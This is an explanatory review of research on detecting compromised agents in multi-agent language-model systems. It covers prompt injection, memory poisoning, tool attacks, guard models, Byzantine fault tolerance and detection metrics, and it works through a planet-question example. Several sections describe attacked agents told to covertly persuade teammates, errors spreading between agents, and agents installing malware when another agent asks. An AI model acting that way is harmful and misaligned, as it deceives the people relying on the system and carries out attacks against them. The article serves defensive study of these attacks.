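# Detecting anomalous modules in multi-agent AI systems

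## What multi-agent systems are and how a single model is defended

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages to complete it. Developers build such systems for software projects and office workflows, where one agent might query a database and another email a summary of the results. Any agent can go wrong, through a fault or tampering, and the others then work from its messages. A module is any separately identifiable part of the system, and in most of this research it is a whole agent. Detecting anomalous modules means finding the ones that have gone wrong, preferably before the damage spreads.

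### Agents, channels and rounds

An agent is a language model with a role, a memory and tools, which acts in several steps towards a goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, a paper that later detectors use as a point of comparison, list four parts:

- The underlying model is the language model that produces the text.
- The role is a function or persona. The developer writes it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with every request.
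- The memory holds the agent's earlier exchanges and any outside knowledge it can look up.
- The tools are external programs such as a web search engine or a document parser.

Several agents can run on the same model and still behave differently because their other parts differ. An agent can therefore be compromised even when its model is sound.

Researchers usually draw the system as a communication graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each permitted message channel. The graph may be a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the hub, or an irregular shape. In each round of work, an agent receives its system prompt, the question and the messages of every agent with an arrow pointing to it, then writes its own message. After the last round, a rule turns the messages into one answer. Wang and colleagues mention a majority vote, a summary written by one agent, and taking the output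 of the agent that acts last.

Papers differ on when agents act. In the formal definition in *G-Safeguard*, agents act in sequence, and each waits for the agents upstream of it. In *BlindGuard*, a later detector (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each agent responds to what its neighbours wrote in the previous round. The example below follows the second convention.

In a simple example, six agents answer a multiple-choice question about whether Earth, Jupiter, Mars or Mercury has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in about ten hours. The agents form a ring in which each exchanges messages with its two neighbors, and the system takes a majority vote. An attacker has rewritten agent 4's instructions to make it argue for Mercury. Agent 6 has not been tampered with, but its initial answer is also wrong.

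| Agent | Answer on its own | Messages it receives | Answer after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter | Mars (from 6), Jupiter (from 2) | Jupiter |
| 2 | Jupiter | Jupiter (from 1), Jupiter (from 3) | Jupiter |
| 3 | Jupiter | Jupiter (from 2), Mercury (from 4) | Jupiter |
| 4 | Mercury | Jupiter (from 3), Jupiter (from 5) | Mercury |
| 5 | Jupiter | Mercury (from 4), Mars (from 6) | Mercury |
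| 6 | Mars | Jupiter (from 5), Jupiter (from 1) | Jupiter |

Agent 4 sends a fluent paragraph arguing that Mercury lies closest to the Sun, moves fastest and therefore has the shortest day. Agent 5 has no neighbour that supports Jupiter, and it switches to Mercury. The same round of messages corrects an honest error by agent 6. The planted error and the correction travel through the same channels, so cutting those channels to block the error would also block the correction.

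Agent 4 is an attacked module, meaning that an attacker altered it directly. Agent 5 is an infected module, which the attacker never touched but which misbehaves because of what it received. Jupiter still wins the vote four to two. If agents 3 and 6 also switched to Mercury in the next round, Mercury would win four to two.

### Three attacks and the part each one alters

Most tests of detectors use the same three attacks, none of which changes the underlying model. Wang and colleagues used them in 2025, Miao and colleagues reused them, and *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses them too.

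Prompt injection alters the agent's instructions. For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the attacked agent that the user would supply an answer and that this answer was certainly right. They also instructed it to find reasons that would persuade the other agents, without mentioning where the answer came from. For mathematics problems, they used a cruder prompt that instructed the agent to contradict the others even when they were correct. An attacker who cannot reach the system prompt can try an indirect injection, which hides a command in a web page or document that the agent will later read. This works because language models do not reliably separate commands from content. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure instruction boundary collapse in *LLM agents security duality*.

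Memory poisoning corrupts what an agent remembers or looks up, without changing its instructions. The attacker inserts invented records of past conversations or alters the database from which the agent retrieves documents. The agent can then be wrong even when it faithfully follows honest instructions.

A tool attack works through the external programs an agent uses. A tool may return a result containing a hidden command, and the agent may then leak data or pass the command on. Researchers usually test tool attacks with InjecAgent, a collection of cases built to study indirect prompt injection, so the boundary between tool attacks and prompt injection is unclear.

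The distinction is even less clear in the experiments. For the tool attack, Wang and colleagues used a system prompt that told the agent it was an attacker and should forward the hidden instruction. For memory poisoning, the prompt told the attacked agent to convince the others of its answer, while normal agents were told only to discuss theirs. In both tests, the researchers changed the agent's instructions as well as the part nominally under attack, so a detector could score well by picking up a pushy tone.

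In the running example, agent 4 could answer "Mercury" because its instructions were rewritten, its memory contains a false astronomy note, or a search tool returned a bad page. Agent 5 might receive the same message word for word in all three cases.

### How developers defend a single model

A single-model defence checks or shapes one model without regard to any other agent. One such defence is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement with a written set of principles that a model applies. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool use, argues that an external verifier is needed because trained models still make mistakes.

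The usual external check is a filter, or guard model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines it as an auxiliary model that assesses the main model's inputs or outputs without modifying the main model. Later work keeps citing the design of *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023), a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The filter receives a list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the model's side. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word also serves as a numerical score.

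Judging the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately was new. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the reply is unsafe, because it counts as criminal planning.

Newer filters have superseded the original Llama Guard. Meta released several more versions, up to Llama Guard 4 in 2025, as the overview of filters in *TRACE* (2026) records, and other developers released their own. A current example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), released in June. It has four billion parameters and takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and a policy that the developer writes. It still outputs one safety label for the prompt and another for the response. On WildGuard, a public test set, the labels were right for 86% of prompts and 92% of responses.

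Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering inputs and outputs covers a model without memory, because there is nothing else to check. "Covers" is generous given those error rates, but Chu is right that a problem has no third place to enter. An agent adds several such places. The filter receives only text, with no information about whether that text rests on a poisoned memory, which agent sent it, or how many other agents will act on it. It can also miss the consequences of an action. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the surrounding words and does not take into account that the deletion is irreversible.

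A filter on agent 4 would pass its message about Mercury, because the message contains no violence, weapons, drugs or crime. NVIDIA's filter would accept a custom policy against false statements, but to apply it, the filter would have to answer the question correctly itself. It would also flag agent 6's honest mistake about Mars along with agent 4's planted one. A developer could paste the whole six-way discussion into the filter, which accepts very long inputs, but it would return one label for the whole discussion. A filter is more likely to catch a tool attack whose hidden command involves something on its list, such as stealing a user's data.

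Single-model defence includes more than text filters. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on agents, describes LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for attempts to bypass safety rules with a scan of generated code and a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal. It also describes ShieldAgent, which tests sequences of actions against rules drawn from policy documents and so can follow an agent through many steps. However, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAS-Guard* that most of these tools monitor a single agent and leave out the routes and trust relations between agents. Xu and colleagues, who graded the maturity of each branch of the research, rated defences centred on the language model as well established and work on multi-agent interaction as largely exploratory.

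### Anomaly detection and how to measure it

Anomaly detection starts from examples of normal behaviour and looks for departures from them. Unlike a filter such as Llama Guard, which starts from a list of harms, it can in principle catch something that nobody thought to list. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In their formal version, an observation x is an anomaly if p(x) ≤ τ, where p(x) is the probability density of x under normal behaviour and τ is a small threshold.

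Hardly anyone knows p in practice, so a detector learns an approximation of it from data. It then gives each new observation an anomaly score, which rises as the observation moves away from normal. The operator picks a cut-off, and the detector flags every observation that scores above it. In a multi-agent system, an observation might be a numerical summary of one agent's message. The response to a flag is often to isolate the agent by cutting its channels so that it can no longer influence the others.

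Supervised training uses labeled examples. Wang and colleagues simulated conversations in which they had planted the attackers, so they knew the correct label for every agent. They trained their detector to assign each agent a probability of being under attack. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the true label, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

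Miao and colleagues object that labels are hard to get because real attackers are rare and camouflaged, and that a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. They instead use unsupervised training, with only conversations from systems that nobody has attacked. This approach also has a weakness, because normal behaviour can change, for example when a team of agents starts on a new kind of task. Ruff and colleagues warn of this problem for anomaly detection in general.

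Papers use different names for training on normal data alone. *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) calls it "unsupervised", as Miao and colleagues do, while *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) calls it "semi-supervised".

To see how the measures work, suppose a detector scores the six agents after the round in the table. Agents 4 and 5 count as anomalous and the other four as normal.

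| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags agents 4 and 6. Agent 4 is a true positive, but agent 6 is a false positive, perhaps because it changed its answer so abruptly. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous agents that the detector flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of normal agents that it flags, here one of four, or 25%. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.35, the detector also flags agent 5, and the false positive rate stays at 25%. If the cut-off is raised to 0.7, the detector no longer flags agent 6 but still misses agent 5.

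AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one. It doesn't require a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has two anomalous and four normal agents, which make eight pairs. Agent 4 outscores all four normal agents, while agent 5 outscores three and scores below agent 6. The anomalous agent therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875. If only the attacked agent counts as anomalous, the same scores give an AUROC of 1, so the result depends on the definition of "anomalous", which researchers dispute.

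A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms. NVIDIA's filter wrongly flagged 6% of the inputs in one set of harmless document questions. A detector with that error rate, checking six sound agents in each of three rounds, would make 18 checks per question. If the errors were independent, about two questions in three would trigger at least one false alarm. If the system isolated flagged agents automatically, each false alarm would remove a working agent.

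Wang and colleagues write in their conclusion that they address "for the first time" anomaly detection and security protection for individual modules of a multi-agent system. That claim assumes the problem is new, and this section asks whether protecting each module is different from protecting one model. Agent 5 gives a wrong answer even though its model, instructions, memory and tools are all as the developer left them. If a good enough check on each agent's inputs and outputs would have prevented that, then defending the group means solving the single-model problem six times.

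## How earlier research framed a faulty or hostile member of a group

In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues claim to be the first to address the whole problem of anomaly detection for individual modules. In their introduction, they claim only to be the first to offer a way to detect attacks inside groups of language-model agents and limit the damage. The difference matters because computer scientists have studied faulty or hostile members of groups since at least the early 1980s. The oldest work Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2018, so they did not weigh their claim against most of that earlier research.

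### Outvoting a traitor without finding it

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes how a reliable computer can cope with a broken part that sends conflicting information to other parts. It presents the problem as a story in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who may send any message they like. The problem predates the paper, and Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the paper was to give the problem its new name.

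The problem reduces to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no solution exists if the messages are unsigned. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack, because the second condition requires loyal lieutenants to obey a loyal commander. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant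 attack and the other retreat, which breaks the first condition, that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order.

In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement when m of them are traitors. The proof reduces any larger case to the case of three generals. Suppose some method let six generals reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two parts would be treacherous, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such method exists for six.

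If one of four generals is a traitor, the other three can still agree on an order. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it heard to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still holds two correct values out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same set of values and so make the same choice. The generals don't need to identify the traitor, and they follow the same procedure when there is none. The number of messages grows quickly, from nine for four generals with one traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

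With unforgeable signatures, three generals are enough to cope with one traitor, because a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" leaves both lieutenants with proof of treachery. This method identifies only traitors who contradict themselves.

On numbers alone, the six agents that were asked which planet has the shortest day could tolerate one traitor, since two would require seven members. But the agents are arranged in a ring, so some of them cannot talk directly. For such groups, Lamport and colleagues offer a version for unsigned messages that needs at least three suitably connected neighbours per traitor, and each agent in the ring has only two neighbours. Signatures would not expose agent 4 either, because it tells both of its neighbours the same thing.

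A more basic difference is that a loyal general follows the procedure whatever the messages contain, whereas Agent 5 was sound at the start and switched its answer to Mercury because of what it read. The number of wrong members can therefore grow during the discussion, while the proof fixes it in advance. Majority voting also assumes, as Lamport and colleagues state, that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. But Agent 6 had the same question as the others and honestly answered Mars. And when agents do different jobs, such as querying a database and writing an email, they don't produce competing answers to vote on.

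### Learning what one component normally does

Computer security took almost the opposite approach of finding the culprit by watching it. Denning (1987) described a general intrusion detector built on profiles, which are statistical descriptions of how a subject, such as a user, normally behaves towards an object, such as a file. Rules update the profiles from the computer's activity logs and report behaviour that departs from the profiles. The design does not assume any particular type of intrusion, which is still the main attraction of anomaly detection.

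Most systems that followed profiled users. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead, and their method is simple enough to work through by hand. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, reserve memory and so on. For each call in a normal run, the researchers recorded which calls came one, two and three places later. Take this normal run of eight calls:

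open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Now suppose a new run has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place. The new run contains 18 pairs of calls at most three places apart, and four of them never occurred in the normal run. For example, "read" now has "open" two places after it. The anomaly score is 4/18, or 22%.

They tested the method on sendmail, a mail-delivery program with a history of documented attacks. They wrote 112 test messages covering normal variations such as long, forwarded and bounced mail. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the database of normal pairs held only about 1,500 entries. Other programs differed clearly from this database. Normal runs of a web server mismatched on about 5% of pairs, and those of one file-listing command on 32%. The method also detected several common intrusions into sendmail and a printing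 program.

This is, fairly literally, anomaly detection for individual modules. Each program gets its own database, fitted to the machine, the software version and local usage, and the detector flags that program alone. Two things limit how far the method carries over to language-model agents. First, Unix had about 180 system calls, so a program's behaviour repeats almost exactly, whereas an agent given a new question writes sentences nobody has recorded before. Later detectors for these agents therefore compare numerical summaries of text. Second, the profile contains nothing about where a program's inputs came from. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to have trouble detecting an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because each program then does its ordinary work for the wrong person. Agent 5 is a similar case, because it reads its neighbours' messages and revises its answer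 as it normally would.

### Agents that watch their teammates

Researchers working on software agents had noticed the same gap by the late 1990s. These agents ran on hand-written plans rather than language models. In *What is Wrong With Us?*, Kaminka and Tambe (1998) collected dozens of failure reports on simulated helicopter pilots for a military training environment. In one failure, two attack helicopters and a scout were to fly to a landmark, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor missed the landmark, so that attacker flew on towards the enemy even though it saw the other one land. Neither teammate objected, but a human watching the screen could see at once that something was wrong.

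Kaminka and Tambe blamed the habit of monitoring each agent by itself. A designer can give an agent conditions to check, but cannot foresee every state, and some failures are spread over several agents. They used teammates as the missing reference, an idea they took from a theory in social psychology about how people judge themselves by comparison with others. The method, which they called socially attentive monitoring, works in steps:

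1. An agent infers what its teammates are doing from their visible movements, without asking them.
2. It compares their plans with its own from the top down, starting with the overall mission and ending with details such as how low to fly.
3. It begins what Kaminka and Tambe called social diagnosis by checking each difference against a model of how teams work. Plans that belong to the team must be the same for everyone, so a difference there is certainly a coordination failure. A difference in an individual's own plan may be harmless.
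4. It works out which belief caused the difference, for example whether the team has reached the landmark, and tries to restore agreement.

In a longer follow-up, *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) gave preliminary figures in which more than 30% of the reported failures were broken relationships between agents. They also compared a central monitor with monitoring by the team members themselves. The central monitor had to watch every member, and because it could not be sure what each was doing, it had to accept either missed failures or false alarms. Team members could avoid both while watching only certain key teammates.

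This strong result depends on the assumption that teammates are not hostile. Kaminka and Tambe compared only teammates for that reason, and they noted that a hostile agent might deceive the monitor. An attacker who rewrites an agent's prompt breaks the assumption by making that agent hostile. The method also detects only disagreement between teammates, so it misses errors they share. In Kaminka and Tambe's convoy example, checking that all the cars have the same heading is a separate task from checking that the heading leads to the destination. If all six agents in the astronomy example settled on Mercury, comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

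Other researchers put the monitor outside the team. In the mid-1990s Staffan Hägg proposed sentinels, extra agents that follow the communication in a group, build models of the other agents and step in when needed. In 1998 Klein and Dellarocas argued in *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents would have to work in complex, error-prone settings such as manufacturing and offices, in groups of very mixed ability. They proposed a shared service so that developers would not each have to build failure handling into every agent. This "coordination doctor" looks for symptoms across the whole system and prescribes a treatment from a stock of general procedures. Its sentinels diagnose each agent from the messages that agent sends and receives.

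As described, the coordination doctor is close to the 2025 design, in which an outside observer also reads the traffic, names a suspect and intervenes. The main difference is that the coordination doctor works from a catalogue of known problems, so it is more like a filter with a list of harms than an anomaly detector. A later book, *From Fault Classification to Fault Tolerance for Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that the standard catalogues of computer faults were not enough, because agents that act on their own initiative need a separate analysis of what can go wrong.

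The closest precedent comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In 2023, two years before *G-Safeguard*, Kazari and colleagues studied how to detect when an attacker has taken over one member of a team of agents that had learned to cooperate. During training, each agent also learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. Afterwards it scores each teammate by how well the predictions fit, and a run of improbable actions marks that teammate as suspect. They also trained attackers to do damage while keeping their scores normal, a test that many later detectors have not faced. Prediction was much easier in this setting because the agents chose from a fixed set of actions and did not argue with one another in prose.

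### Language-model agents before 2025

Early work on language-model agents mostly started over with the single model. Wang and colleagues describe the defences of the time as custom-made for the part under attack, with separate methods for the prompt, the memory and the tools. A typical prompt defence adds text to the user's request reminding the model to answer responsibly. Wang and colleagues object that such defences ignore an agent's neighbours, and that a defence tailored to one arrangement of agents and tools may not fit another.

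The first complaint is fair for most of that literature, but not all of it. The paper's own reference list includes *PsySafe*, from January 2024, whose full title describes a framework for "attack, defense, and evaluation of multi-agent system safety". Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of an attack on agents' memory and do not discuss the defence. So some researchers were already trying to protect groups of language-model agents, whether or not it worked well.

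*NetSafe*, from October 2024, contributed the idea of treating the group as a graph. It studied how misinformation, bias and harmful content spread through agents connected in different shapes, and how the shape itself affects the group's safety. *G-Safeguard* shares five of its eight authors with *NetSafe* and reads as its sequel, moving from how an attack spreads to which agent to cut off. The later data show why the shape seemed worth studying. In one prompt-injection test, about a quarter of the agents in both a chain and a star were wrong before any discussion, but after three rounds the share was 55% in the chain and 74% in the star.

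### How standards bodies divide the problem now

Official and industry guidance has since adopted the distinction between single-agent and multi-agent systems, though not consistently. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a series of control overlays, each of which adapts security controls from its general catalogue to one use of AI. Its August 2025 plan lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate uses. On this view, a company that connects several agents needs a different set of safeguards, because applying the single-agent set to each agent would not be enough.

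OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, mixes the two approaches in its December 2025 top ten for agentic applications. Some entries, such as tool misuse and memory and context poisoning, are based on the part attacked, as the older defences were. Others, such as insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, make sense mainly when agents interact. The entry on rogue agents comes closest to an anomalous module. The poisoned memory of agent 4 would therefore fall under one heading and its effect on agent 5 under another.

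It is hard to say how well such documents cover multi-agent risks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. Its summary gives OWASP's work on agents the highest overall coverage, 65.3%, but also states that no framework covers a majority of any of the nine threat categories. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by three. In that case, 65.3% means an average score of 1.96, just under the middle of the scale, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

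The study is also weak evidence that multi-agent threats are fundamentally different from the risks of a single model. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative model draft the threats, about 1,700 at first, and instructed it to explain why each one differs from single-model risks. That instruction would produce a list of distinct threats even if the differences were not fundamental. Some of the examples are still persuasive. In one, an agent builds a command from untrusted data and passes it to a second agent, which runs it without the context needed to identify it as unsafe.

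Chu's survey divides an agent system differently, into seven layers, with memory, tools and coordination between agents each in their own layer. It offers a proof that a safeguard at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The proof doesn't cover attacks that spread between layers. An agent with a poisoned memory sooner or later writes a message based on it, and Wang and colleagues' detector looks for such agents in the messages. Layers are useful for deciding who is responsible for which safeguard, but they are a poor guide to where signs of an attack will appear.

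### What was new in 2025

The claim to be first, as Wang and colleagues word it in their conclusion, does not hold. Forrest and colleagues learned the normal behaviour of individual components in 1996, sentinels were reading agents' messages by the end of the 1990s, and Kazari and colleagues scored individual members of a team under attack in 2023. The idea that a group's connections matter to its safety came from *NetSafe* and, in a different form, from the Byzantine generals problem.

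The narrower claim in the introduction is more plausible. *G-Safeguard* trains a detector on the messages between language-model agents and the graph of who writes to whom, then uses it to identify suspect agents and cut their outgoing channels. None of the older work described here does all of that for agents that communicate in free text. It is less certain that nobody else did it before February 2025, because the main evidence is the paper's own literature review, which omits the defence in *PsySafe*.

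The 2025 work did not adopt what may be the more useful part of the earlier research, the Byzantine approach of tolerating faulty members without having to detect them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their detector identifies an attacker, some other agents have already gone wrong. The Byzantine approach avoids this delay, but it requires spare members that do the same job and cannot be persuaded to change their answers. Language-model agents often meet neither requirement. Detection is useful mainly in systems where these requirements are not met, and there it has to deal with agents such as agent 5, which went wrong only because it believed a neighbour.

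## Why guarding each model separately may not protect the group

The case for treating a group of agents as a separate problem from its members rests on four claims of unequal strength: bad output spreads, agents trust each other too readily, the damage from a fault depends on where in the group it occurs, and the meaning of a message depends on its context.

### Bad output becomes a neighbour's input

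Suppose the six agents discuss the shortest day for two more rounds, and the discussion goes badly.

| Agent | Before discussion | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | Mercury |
| 2 | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | Mercury |
| 3 | Jupiter | Jupiter | Mercury | Mercury |
| 4 (attacked) | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| 5 | Jupiter | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
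| 6 | Mars | Jupiter | Mercury | Mercury |

In round 2, agent 3 reads agent 4's argument a second time and accepts it. Agent 6, which had just switched from Mars to Jupiter, reads agent 5's argument for Mercury. In round 3, agent 6 passes the argument for Mercury to agent 1, and agent 3 passes it to agent 2. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 has exchanged a message with the attacked module.

The timing of the response matters. If the operator isolates agent 4 after round 1, only agent 5 still argues for Mercury, and its one remaining neighbour supports Jupiter. If the operator waits until after round 2, three of the five remaining agents favour Mercury, and isolating agent 4 no longer changes the majority. The ring slows the spread of the error, because the error can reach at most two new agents per round. If every agent could write to every other, the other five would all read agent 4's argument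 in round 1.

Two 2024 papers made this worry well known. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, showed malicious behaviour spreading through agents' conversations and stored memories. According to its title, a single image could subvert a million agents "exponentially fast". *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, described malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent, and found that more capable models carried out the attack more effectively. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues object that the attack in *Prompt Infection* also relied on the agents' outside environment, so it does not isolate the effect of messages between agents.

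Wang and colleagues measured how attacks spread through chains of agents. In chains running on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate on general-knowledge questions rose from 20% at the start to 34% after three rounds. For tool attacks it rose from 3% to 37%, even though they had picked cases that failed against GPT-4o-mini. But on mathematics problems, the rate in chains running on GPT-4o fell from 14% to 11%, perhaps because agents can check arithmetic more easily than facts.

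A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that no new kind of detector is needed, because a check that stopped agent 4's first message would have left nothing to spread. On this view, spread makes a missed message more harmful but no harder to recognise. That seems right for a self-copying prompt, which leaves similar text wherever it goes. It is less convincing for agent 5, which restates a false belief in its own words and passes on no instruction that a filter could find.

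### Agents may obey each other more readily than they obey users

A model that refuses a user's instruction may follow the same instruction from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues tested this on 18 models from 2024 and 2025 by trying to make an agent with terminal access install malware. Seventeen models ran the malware when the command came from a user, 15 when it came from a document that the agent looked up, and all 18 when it came from a second agent that had read such a document.

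These percentages count a model as vulnerable if the attack worked even once across six prompts with up to three runs each, which pushes all three figures towards 100%. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the attack worked about 74% of the time from a user, 58% from a document and 82% from another agent. Nearly all of the gap between users and agents comes from the four models that resisted users best (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4). Together they obeyed a user on 6 of 24 prompts and another agent on 18. For the other 14 models, it made almost no difference whether the request came from a user or an agent. Chance explains some of the increase in the four models, since any group picked for low scores tends to score higher on a second test. But the increase is large, which suggests that whatever taught these models to refuse users did not carry over to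 requests from agents.

However, the comparison has a serious flaw because more than the sender changed. In the user and document tests, pushy text surrounded the command, such as demands to run it immediately without asking for confirmation. The second agent passed on the bare command, and the receiving agent's system prompt told it to expect requests from other agents. A model might therefore have refused suspicious wording and accepted a request that looked routine. A fair test would also send the bare command from a user.

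Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the models of late 2026. The nearest recent test is *Under the Influence* (2026), in which six frontier models worked with an adviser that sometimes tried to mislead them. The models were susceptible, even though they could assess the adviser's intentions accurately when asked. The paper partly supports the sceptics, because a developer can apply both of its remedies to one model at a time. One is a prompt that makes the model warier, and the other is a procedure that makes it estimate the adviser's motives before acting. Better training may also remove excessive trust, if training is what causes it.

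### The same fault does different damage in different places

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent at a time into six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made an agent faulty either by rewriting its profile so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They measured how much worse each system became at coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

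| Team structure | How agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that confer | 5.5% |

The same paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault. The ranking is probably more reliable than the sizes of the losses, since it was the same for both models and both kinds of fault.

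The effect of a fault also depended on the faulty agent's role in its team. In a simulated software company, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In a two-agent team, faults in the agent that gives instructions also did more damage. However, inserted errors improved one debating team's judgements of texts by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents rechecking their work or breaking out of a repetitive discussion.

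Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a very different ranking when they dropped, delayed or altered messages between working agents. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use the same names for different designs. In the later study, the flat team had a second path that carried the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent, while the hierarchical team had only one path. In the earlier study, the agent at the top of a hierarchy saw several versions of the same answer. Both results fit the rule that a team can survive a fault if a correct copy of the information still reaches the agent that decides.

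The same rule explains why the effect of deleting a message depends on the stage of the work. In one set of website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a message while agents without a second path were still collecting data. The agents later obtained the data again in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the researchers deleted the final handoff instead, every run failed.

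Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the agents' roles as well as the shape of the graph. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the graph fixed and changed only the roles, and one self-spreading attack went from succeeding on nearly all tasks to succeeding on very few.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *MASTER* whether an attacker gains from knowing the agents' roles and connections. Their attack first asks the agents to introduce themselves, which reveals each one's role and neighbours, and then tailors a harmful request to the team. After eight rounds, the full attack had a success rate of 96.4%. The rate was the same without the connections and 99.5% without the roles. The extra information made the agents' harmful work better coordinated and more consistent with their roles, but hardly affected whether they did it. Success rates varied much more with the underlying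 model, from 28.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rates in *MASTER* also climb steeply from round to round, but this is weak evidence of infection because every agent receives the user's request, including the attack, as soon as a neighbour's message activates it. In the first round, when only the starting agent has replied, no rate exceeds 20%. That would fit if the rates are shares of agents in teams of five, and much of the later rise may come from the other four agents starting to reply.

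Position is the weakest of the four claims as a reason for a new kind of detector. Knowing an agent's position helps an operator decide which agents to watch most closely and where to add a second path. But a bad instruction from a product manager is not necessarily harder to recognise than bad code from an engineer. An operator could run the same single-model check on both and make it more sensitive for the more influential one.

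### A filter may lack the context to judge a message

A message that is routine from one agent can be alarming from another. Suppose a company has ten agents, nine of which handle customer records in a fifth of their messages. The tenth writes public announcements and should never send such records. Records then appear in about 18% of all messages, so a detector trained on the pooled traffic will treat them as ordinary, even when they come from the tenth agent.

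In the notation used earlier, the detector flags a message x if p(x) ≤ τ, but it should flag x if p(x | c) ≤ τ, where c is the context, including the sender's role and the user's request. Changing τ doesn't fix this, because identical messages get the same score even when their contexts differ.

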